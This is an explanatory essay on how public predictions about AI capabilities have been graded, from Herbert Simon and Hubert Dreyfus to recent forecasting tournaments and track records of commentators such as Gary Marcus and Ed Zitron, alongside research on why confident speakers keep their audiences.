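# Holding public claims about AI capabilities to account

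## Confident claims about AI and what it means to hold someone to them

People have made public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to make computers do things that take intelligence in humans, since the field began in the 1950s. Researchers, company heads, philosophers and newspaper columnists all make them. Many are categorical claims, which leave no room for doubt. A categorical claim that AI cannot or will not do something is a limit claim, and one that AI will do something by a stated or implied date is an arrival claim. Both kinds have often turned out wrong, but the people who made them have often kept their audiences. In response, forecasters, psychologists and bloggers have developed ways to hold speakers to their claims, such as wording a claim so that it can be shown wrong, grading it, publishing the grades and betting on the result.

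### Which claims events can settle

"Machines cannot understand language" is a limit claim in principle, with no date and covering every machine anyone will ever build. Waiting can never prove it right, because a later machine might succeed. A machine could prove it wrong, but only if the speaker has said what would count as understanding. If good translation counts, a program that translates well refutes the claim, but if the speaker means an inner experience that no behavior reveals, nothing a program does can test it. Philosophers still debate that second version, but it doesn't predict what future software will be able to do.

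A claim that AI won't do something can come true only if it has a date. "No AI system will translate a novel to a publisher's satisfaction before 2030" fails if a system does so before then, and comes true if none has by the end of 2029. An arrival claim, which predicts that AI will do something by a certain date, comes true as soon as AI does it and fails if the deadline passes first. Both kinds of claim still need written settlement criteria, the rules that decide whether the prediction came true, by what date and on whose evidence. An arrival claim that says only "soon" has no deadline, so it can't be shown to have failed.

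Claims about the present, such as "models have not improved in a year", are often harder to check than they look. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), an attack on the young field, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described AI as stagnating after some early successes. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the MIT computer scientist Seymour Papert asked how anyone was measuring progress and how much of it would count as refuting Dreyfus, questions that needed answers before "stagnation" could be more than an impression.

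Speakers often move from one of these kinds of claim to another, usually without noticing. A speaker might say that models have not improved this year, conclude that the method has hit a wall, and then conclude that machines will never do a given task. Even excellent evidence for the first claim may give little support to the last.

### Herbert Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, made one of the best-known failed arrival claims when he wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue of forecasts that have missed or are still open, dates the sentence to 1965 and cites Simon's book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original context for the grant-maker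 Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and no machine came close by either year.

Muehlhauser thinks that quoting Simon's sentence alone makes it seem bolder than it was. Simon went on to list work that people would keep: some manual jobs, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services where people deal face to face. But he based the list on the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, under which people keep the tasks where machines have the smallest relative edge, even if machines could do everything. The list is therefore a forecast about employment. Simon made the claim about capability just before it, without qualification, and that claim was wrong.

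An earlier set of Simon's forecasts is more instructive to grade. It comes from a 1957 speech that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and delivered himself. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a blog post on the speech, remarks on how much the two men expected within about ten years, though they were very well informed. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, that one would discover and prove an important new theorem, and that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

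The chess forecast is easy to check, since there is a world champion and everyone can find out who it is. According to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, the strongest programs of 1968 were well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, thirty years late. The theorem forecast is harder to judge. A prominent reviewer, W. Ross Ashby, praised a program for finding a proof in geometry that the greatest mathematicians had overlooked for 2,000 years. Dreyfus looked it up and found that the theorem was the schoolroom one about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle, and that the proof went back to Pappus, around AD 300. The proof therefore didn't count as "new", but even if it had, people could have argued for years over whether it was "important".

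### What Dreyfus wrote about chess

In 1967 Papert arranged a chess game between Dreyfus and MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program won easily. According to the popular story, Dreyfus had said that no computer would ever play even amateur chess.

Dreyfus's 1965 sentence was a claim about the present rather than a prediction. It begins "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", and goes on to mock Simon with the remark that the world championship was only two years away. Dreyfus had grounds for the claim. Simon and his colleagues had rated the leading programs as mediocre, and in 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten theirs in 35 moves. When a computing newsletter printed the MacHack game with Dreyfus's phrase as the only comment, he protested that he had stated a fact and predicted nothing. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), the last edition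 of his 1972 book, makes the same complaint about Alvin Toffler, whose bestseller *Future Shock* had printed the "ever" version.

Papert was unimpressed, and he had a point. Dreyfus might not have written the sentence had he known that a strong program was about to appear. It was part of an argument about where AI was heading, and readers took it as evidence for that argument.

The 1965 paper contains doubts about the future of computer chess, but they are hard to state precisely. Dreyfus granted that a computer could in principle calculate a finite game like chess to the end, so the obstacle was only practical. He was more pessimistic about programs that use rules of thumb to discard unpromising moves. Such a program has to judge, for instance, whether a piece is in danger. That depends on other features of the position, some of which depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A person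 stops defining terms when the decision at hand is clear enough. Dreyfus argued that a program must either break off this circular analysis crudely, and so play crudely, or continue it forever. He put chess in a class of activities open to digital computers to "only a small extent", and concluded of intelligent activity in general that "the boundary is near".

Papert pressed the question of how near the boundary was with a dilemma. MacHack's creditable tournament play was either a significant development or it wasn't. If it wasn't, the boundary might lie beyond most human players, and the optimists Dreyfus mocked were not deluded. If it was, the reasoning used to place the boundary had already failed once, and nobody could say where to trust it. Dreyfus had given no criterion for deciding between the two.

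Dreyfus's book went further than the paper. He wrote that MacHack had improved for a while and then seemed to reach saturation, which was just what one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. Twenty-five years later, a digital computer beat the world champion. Dreyfus had expected a plateau and there wasn't one, though a defender can reply that Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, an approach he had left open in principle. He was still wrong about chess, but the claim he got wrong was milder and later than the one people remember.

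The boldest claim about limits in Dreyfus's 1965 paper is that everyday activities such as translating natural language and recognizing distorted patterns are "totally intractable" for digital computers. Ordinary phones now do both. Muehlhauser, who finds the paper largely correct about the AI of its day, reads "digital computer" as loose shorthand for a computer programmed with the methods of the time. That reading makes the claim much easier to defend, but it is hard to reconcile with a 1967 article, which Papert quotes, where Dreyfus says his argument is about the digital computer as a kind of machine. By 1992 Dreyfus had narrowed his target to programs built from explicit facts and rules. He welcomed neural networks, which learn from examples and which researchers were simulating on digital computers.

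The comparison is somewhat unfair to Simon. He said which title a program would win and by when, so anyone can see that he was wrong. Dreyfus wrote about the same game but set no date and no level of play that programs would fail to reach, and half a century later people still argue about whether he was right.

### Putting a number on it

Part of the problem is that neither man said how sure he was. A probability forecast gives the chance, such as 70%, that a described event will happen by a given date. A single forecast is hard to fault. If an event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, the forecaster may have misjudged it, or it may have been one of the three in ten such events that would be expected not to happen. Testing a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts, which can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If the forecasts are well calibrated,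 about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen.

Suppose a columnist makes ten forecasts about AI for the coming year, such as that a certain model will be released by June or that an AI will pass a certain exam. She gives five of them a probability of 80% and the other five 60%. If she is well calibrated, about four of the first five and three of the second five will happen, or about seven in all. A rival declares that all ten will happen. If seven do, he can claim as many hits as she can, but he was certain about three forecasts that turned out wrong, whereas she had told her readers to expect about three misses.

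Ten forecasts is a small sample, though, so luck can affect the result. If each of ten unrelated events really has a 70% chance of happening, as the forecaster said, five or fewer will still happen about 15% of the time. AI forecasts are also seldom unrelated. One surprising model can settle half of them at once, so ten forecasts may provide only as much evidence as three or four unrelated ones.

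A track record is all of a person's gradable predictions and their results, including the misses, which people leave out. Cold Takes' *Track records for those who have made lots of predictions*, a blog post that collects such records, uses the cartoonist Scott Adams as a warning. Adams drew attention with highly confident predictions that Donald Trump would win in 2016, but when someone else scored a longer list of his predictions, the results were very bad. That list included a 0% chance that Joe Biden would win his party's nomination.

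Comparing two people's forecasting records is hard because anyone can improve a score by choosing easier questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. When the journalist Matthew Yglesias published 25 forecasts for 2021 with probabilities attached, the blog Astral Codex Ten praised him for it but pointed out that his score would mean little by itself. It helps to have others answer the same questions. Yglesias gave a 70% chance that Israel and Saudi Arabia would establish diplomatic relations that year. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who had about two more months to think, gave it 38%. It didn't happen, and there are formulas for converting the difference between such forecasts into a score.

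### A record, a standard, an audience, a consequence

Accountability for a claim has four parts: a record of what the person said, a standard for judging it, an audience that sees the judgment, and a consequence. The consequence can be mild, such as a lost bet or readers giving the person's next forecast less weight. Astral Codex Ten argues that people should not be banished for a single wrong forecast, since good forecasters are sometimes wrong too.

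Simon's chess forecast was on record, and there was a standard for judging it. In 1965 Dreyfus said he hoped the field would meet in November 1967, the tenth anniversary of Simon's speech, to compare its vision with reality. He later reported that no one noticed the anniversary at any of the field's many meetings. Simon went on to win the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize, both for other work.

Records of past predictions can be unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Muehlhauser found that Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and that the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Minsky was not a neutral witness, and he had made a bold forecast in 1967 that is undisputed, that the problem of AI would be substantially solved within a generation. But The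 Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists the magazine quotation without mentioning the denial. It also includes only claims about AI's arrival that failed or are still open, so it can't show how accurate any forecaster was overall. Forecasters sometimes alter the record themselves. Cold Takes points to evidence that a famous sports analyst edited old rankings to improve them in hindsight.

A standard can also test something other than what was claimed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The Archive marks him wrong because the number of radiologists in the United States has grown. That is a fair objection to his advice, but his forecast was about performance, and judging it requires comparing how well machines and radiologists read scans.

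Most commentary on AI lacks at least one of the four parts, usually the standard, though this is an impression rather than a count. Columnists can repeat "AI is overhyped" or "AI will change everything" for decades, for example, because neither claim sets a point at which it can be judged. Cold Takes reports that Open Philanthropy mostly gave up on assessing very long-range forecasts in general, partly because people hadn't made clear enough predictions or attached probabilities. In other cases the consequence is missing. Astral Codex Ten recalls the pundits who were certain that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They were publicly proved wrong and some apologized, but a week later they were treated as authorities again. The same post allows that some good commentary makes no testable forecast, such as an explanation of why a statistic misleads. The problem is writers who claim that exemption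 one day and make predictions the next.

Legislators and the public are the least able to check claims about AI. They can seldom test a system properly or follow the technical dispute, so they are left with a conclusion and the speaker's credentials. Governments have both cut and increased funding on the basis of such conclusions. In 1966, after US agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation, an expert committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In the 1970s, a critical report by James Lighthill led Britain to end support for AI research at all but two universities. In 1981, Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and Britain then restored the funding it had cut.

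The translation committee may well have been right about its own time, since useful machine translation took decades to arrive. But it had much less evidence for its view of the 1966 systems' prospects than for its finding about the systems themselves. Similarly, a legislator who hears today that AI cannot do some job cannot tell from the claim alone whether the witness tried using AI for that job last week or believes on principle that it cannot be done.

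## How past claims about AI have turned out

A legislator who can't judge a claim about AI on its merits can still ask how often such claims have come true. Many people who follow the field believe that those who say what AI cannot do keep being proved wrong. Counting famous failures can't test that belief, because a claim often becomes famous by failing. Better evidence comes from forecasters who answered the same written questions before anyone knew the outcomes.

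### A forecasting tournament from 2022

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Some were experts on one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, and the organizers graded the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

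The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very hard contest for school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's results summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Neither group had made a limit claim, and a single surprise could be bad luck, but AI also did better than expected on three other questions. These asked how well it would score on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The benchmarks covered competition mathematics, exam questions from many subjects, and questions about long texts. Superforecasters had given scores that high a chance of between 7% and 20%, and experts between 21% and 44%. Across all four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average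 probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Most of these results came from the same improvement in language models, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Still, anyone who had answered "no chance" in 2022 would have been further off than either group.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they captured only 0.01 million. A general distrust of new technology therefore can't explain why these forecasters underestimated progress in AI.

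Someone who expected no change on every question in the tournament would have scored respectably overall but terribly on AI. The organizers compared participants with two simple baselines that need no expertise, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters failed to beat either baseline, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

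### Eighteen months of faster progress

The tournament's organizers now run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025, panelists forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

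The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was based on very few problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. The set had only 15, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The experts did underestimate the models, but the score is a poor measure of how much, because each problem changes it by almost seven percentage points.

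A second LEAP question used a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five, based on how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Most of the increase that the panel expected by December had therefore happened while the survey was still open.

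In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of such forecasts, including his own as a panel member. The table gives some of his comparisons.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
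| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's LiveCodeBench figure is higher than the Institute's, possibly because the set of problems changes over time. Both figures are above what forecasters had expected for a year later. Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, but he had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030.

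Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A model that has gone from 2% to 4% looks stuck, but a few more doublings would take it most of the way to 100%. Many people who said AI was hopeless at some task probably misread low scores in the same way.

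Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he was partly grading his own March 2025 article, in which he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. But he also reports results that went against him, such as a revenue forecast of $225 billion that may prove too high. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A listener who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

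Even bold forecasts were sometimes too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI soon reaches human level and then rapidly improves itself, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved a little more slowly than the scenario predicted, at 70% to 90% of its speed.

### Famous problems in mathematics

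The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. It asked them when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that the median estimate was about 2054.

On July 19, 2026, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. In September AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The median researcher's forecast was off by about 28 years. Todd had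 put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

Surveys like this are unreliable for reasons unrelated to AI's progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, looked at earlier surveys that asked when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year, and rewording the question can shift it by ten to 15 years. Nobody should have treated 2054 as the profession's settled opinion. But wording alone can hardly account for an error of 28 years, and these respondents knew the technology better than almost anyone.

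The Millennium problems are a fair test of the doubters' claims because doubters proposed this test themselves. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many others said there would be plenty of warning before AI took over the world. One such warning would be AI solving Millennium problems, and that would be the time to panic. Even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed. Aaronson is now exasperated by people who respond to each such result by naming the next thing AI hasn't done.

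### Schmidt's forecast and Marcus's reply

Todd found very few people who predicted this. One was Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, one of a yearly series of posts that collect and grade forecasts, quotes him calling it "likely in my opinion" that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would emerge within a year, and world-class programmers within one or two. Todd dates the forecast to July 2025. That same month, Schmidt said on LinkedIn that it was reasonable to expect specialized "AI savants in every field within five years", as Smith (2025) reported in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail*.

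Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the mathematics forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

Unlike Marcus, Schmidt had hedged his claim. He also never said what would make an AI a world-class mathematician, so a strict judge could object that great mathematicians decide which questions are worth asking as well as proving hard theorems. The timing was also close. The Jacobian result came almost exactly a year after Schmidt spoke, and the Navier–Stokes result about two months later. The harshest reasonable verdict is that Schmidt was slightly late. "Pure fantasy" is hard to defend as a description of something so near.

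For a while Marcus seemed to be winning. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 went badly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked of a bubble. Later that month, the *Fortune* article *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) presented the backlash as "validating" what Marcus had been saying for years. But Schmidt's forecast still had about eleven months to run, and a disappointing product and nervous investors were weak evidence about what AI would be able to prove by then.

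When OpenAI released its large batch of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the company had disclosed neither its method nor how often the model failed. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or a clever use of proof-checking software that would not help outside mathematics. These are good questions, but they concern how general the ability is, and Schmidt's forecast was about mathematics.

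Marcus has a better record on other predictions. Early in 2025 he predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of the year, and Taylor marks him correct. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus recounts that he had also offered to bet against Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, a deadline that has also passed.

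*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by a writer who posts as davegoldblatt, is the largest attempt to grade Marcus. It covers 2,218 claims from 474 blog posts, checked against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong, and did best on specific, technical criticisms. But a critic noted in a discussion on the site frontpage that language models had graded the claims and no human had checked the verdicts. The dataset's creator conceded that having language models judge claims about language models was a real weakness.

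Other commenters there raised a more basic problem, which is that many of Marcus's claims are about faults everyone can see, such as language models making things up. A person can be right about hundreds of present faults and still predict poorly which of them will last. The grading also predates the mathematical results of that summer.

### Ed Zitron's predictions

Ed Zitron, a technology writer who runs a public-relations firm, is more categorical than Marcus. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu calls him the most widely cited AI skeptic he has seen and checks how Zitron's predictions turned out.

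In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and grew by 30% in the first half of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft each grew by roughly a third between 2023 and 2025. Luu admits that one could still say Meta is dying, since Zitron gave no date. But Zitron attributed the rush into AI to a lack of growth, and all three companies were growing.

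Zitron was just as sure that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of the year was unrealistic. He called it "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and said it should have been the chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million users. Luu argues that people who use language that strong should almost never be wrong, so even one such error is a sign of serious overconfidence.

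Zitron has made claims about what AI can do as well as about the business. The commenter simianwords has collected passages he wrote in 2024, including "I believe we're reaching the upper limits about what generative AI can do". According to Luu, Zitron reasoned that models would keep making things up as often as they did then, which would hold their performance at roughly the 2024 level. Luu thought this was wrong even at the time, because software can catch many of a model's mistakes, for example by running the code it writes and sending it back when it fails. In January 2026 Zitron said that models were basically the same as a year before, although AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad during that year.

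Luu's contempt for Zitron is plain, so it matters how he chose the predictions. He had seen a list of Zitron's failures on Reddit and couldn't tell whether its compiler had chosen them fairly. He therefore asked ChatGPT for a list that didn't favor right or wrong predictions, read the posts it linked to, and dropped predictions that couldn't be proved wrong. At least one entry on the Reddit list was unfair. It was a supposedly failed prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but Zitron had written that the company would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left that prediction out because he thought it could hardly have been wrong. A defender of Zitron might reply that this removes a success from the record. Luu says that his post almost certainly contains errors, and he has already corrected one. However, the revenue and user figures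 don't depend on his judgment, and they are enough to reflect badly on Zitron's record.

Some of Zitron's forecasts remain open. In October 2025, the newsletter Understanding AI described him as expecting OpenAI to collapse within the next few years. If it does, he will have been right about the company, but that is a separate question from what the technology can do.

### Promises with dates on them

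Luu had earlier been just as hard on optimists. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say 86% of his predictions were right, but Luu checked the same predictions and put the figure at 7%. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted unlimited human lifespans by 2011. Luu sees Zitron as Kurzweil's pessimistic counterpart, since each follows a failed prediction with much the same one and a later date.

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists is the classic case for critics of the industry, and Marcus makes it the centerpiece of *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*. Hinton called it "completely obvious" that neural networks would do better than radiologists by 2021, but people were still arguing about it long after that date. If medical schools had taken his advice to stop training radiologists, patients would have had fewer doctors to read their scans.

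Recent predictions with deadlines haven't done much better. Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025, ten of which said that something would happen. Nine of the ten were false, some only narrowly, and the other was partly right. The false ones include Musk's and that of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025. One forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard general-knowledge benchmark, by the end of the year, but the best score Taylor found was about 37%. Of the two skeptical predictions, Marcus's was right, and Taylor's own, that models would still fail at a type of word puzzle that humans find easy, was wrong.

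Todd found that people had mostly expected too little of AI, and Taylor found that they had mostly expected too much. Both can be right, because Todd's forecasters were answering questions that somebody else had set, while Taylor's had volunteered their predictions. As Taylor points out, people who make striking forecasts about the coming year tend to be those who expect a lot from it. The size of the errors matters too. In 2024 one of Taylor's forecasters, Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. He was wrong, but the Navier–Stokes result came only about nine months after his deadline, whereas the AI researchers in the survey had been off by decades.

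The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also makes dated predictions. Each edition since 2018 has ended with several predictions for the next twelve months, and the report's team grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. That is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

Getting about half right is better than it sounds, because many of these predictions named a particular deal or threshold that would be unlikely in any given year. But the predictions have no probabilities attached, so readers can't tell whether the team expected to be right half the time or nearly always. The team also grades itself, although it publishes a reason for each verdict. In the latest round it rated five of the ten predictions as partial hits, so a stricter judge could reach a noticeably worse result.

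Most of the team's failed predictions were right about the direction of events but too early. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked that prediction wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. The team considers its worst recent miss to be its skeptical prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

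Doubters did better on the economy. By the time of Todd's review in October 2026, AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment. Most forecasters, including Todd, had also expected this, and the main exceptions were those who had predicted an upheaval. One failed prediction in Taylor's collection was that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

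Understanding AI compares the delay to the slow adoption of electric motors. They went on sale in the 1880s, but factories didn't widely use them until the 1920s, because owners first had to rebuild plants designed around a single steam engine. Companies may also need years to reorganize around AI. If so, a forecaster who correctly predicts what AI can do could still be badly wrong about how soon it changes the economy.

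The same newsletter shows how doubters can overstate their case. In a *New York Times* article, Marcus cited a study by an MIT group in which 95% of companies that ran AI pilot projects found little or no return. But that failure rate applied to custom-built tools. Pilots using general models such as ChatGPT led to successful adoption 40% of the time.

### The claims nobody has counted

Nobody has drawn a random sample of public claims about AI, so the share of limit claims or arrival claims that has failed is unknown. The people in these records either volunteered to make forecasts or attracted someone who wanted to check them. Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample. Luu picked Zitron because so many people cite him, and less famous skeptics may well be more careful. The tournament and the panel are more systematic, but their participants gave numbers and ranges, unlike a columnist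 who writes "never." Sarma and colleagues add that the field still has too few settled forecasts to test anyone's calibration properly.

Counting only the claims that events have settled would give a misleading picture of how accurate past claims about AI were. If someone claims that AI will never do a task and gives no end date, the claim can be proven wrong but not right, so every settled claim of this kind is a failure. The opposite bias affects undated claims that AI will do something one day, because they can only be settled by coming true. Suppose ten writers in 2016 each named a different task that AI would never do, and AI has since done four of them. A list of settled claims would show four failures and no successes, even if the other six writers turn out to be right.

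A fair comparison would need dated claims, but some doubters avoid dates. Luu notes that after several missed predictions, Zitron wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time" and then made fewer dated predictions.

The choice of years would also matter. Progress was slower than Herbert Simon and his colleagues promised, but faster than forecasters expected in 2025. Someone who doubted every AI forecast would have looked wise for much of the twentieth century and foolish in 2026. To allow for this, a researcher could collect every dated prediction about AI from a few newspapers and broadcasters over several decades, before checking how any of them turned out. One reader of Taylor's post suggested a smaller project, a program that would automatically collect and grade the predictions of about a hundred leading AI commentators over the past couple of years.

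## Why confident claims survive being wrong

People keep listening to commentators whose predictions are often wrong, partly because they rarely see a record of how accurate those predictions were. They do notice how sure a speaker sounds, and psychologists have tested in experiments what people conclude from that.

### What people read into confidence

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) describes three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser had given the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to a Wake Forest University press release on the work, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisers were right about the same number of stocks, but two-thirds of the students would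 rather have hired the overconfident one. They thought he knew more. In the third experiment, his confidence also affected how often students thought he had been right.

There is some reason to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, since people who know more do often sound more confident. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that listeners presume a speaker's confidence is justified until they learn otherwise.

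Confidence can reduce a speaker's credibility once listeners catch a mistake. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two experiments with invented court cases from *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007). In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. When the key witness made no visible error, students found absolute certainty more credible than doubt. When the witness got the time of the thief's departure wrong by an hour and a half, students trusted the confident witness less than the hesitant one. In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting testimony from two witnesses to a car accident. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that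 day, and then they found the hesitant one more credible.

On this evidence, a pundit who says "never" should lose the audience at the first clear miss. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) shows when that happens and when it doesn't. In the study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with a fictional adviser's help. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and modest ones 30%. Some advisers of each type were right about the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight after each of these guesses. On a five-point credibility scale, they rated inaccurate advisers 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if modest. They rated accurate advisers 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if modest.

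In a second experiment, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied how easy it was to check the adviser. One group learned after each photograph how far off the advice had been, a second group never learned, and a third could trade one of the lottery tickets they were earning toward a $100 prize for the information. The table shows how far participants moved toward the advice, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it completely.

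| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Modest adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The gap in the top row is small enough to be chance. People who got free information relied on the adviser's accuracy, moving 0.82 of the way toward accurate advisers and 0.53 of the way toward inaccurate ones. In the other two groups, the adviser's confidence made a reliable difference, but accuracy did not.

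Confidence also made people less likely to check. Of those with a modest adviser, 53% bought information at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. People who never bought information moved about twice as far toward confident advisers as toward modest ones. Among buyers, confidence made no difference. But participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been less easily swayed from the start.

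A claim about AI is much harder to check than a lottery ticket. In the laboratory, a bad adviser's errors came to light within moments, five times in a row, but a bad forecast about AI may not be proved wrong for years, and by then few readers remember it. Someone has to go back through old posts and look up the outcomes, as Luu did with Ed Zitron's record.

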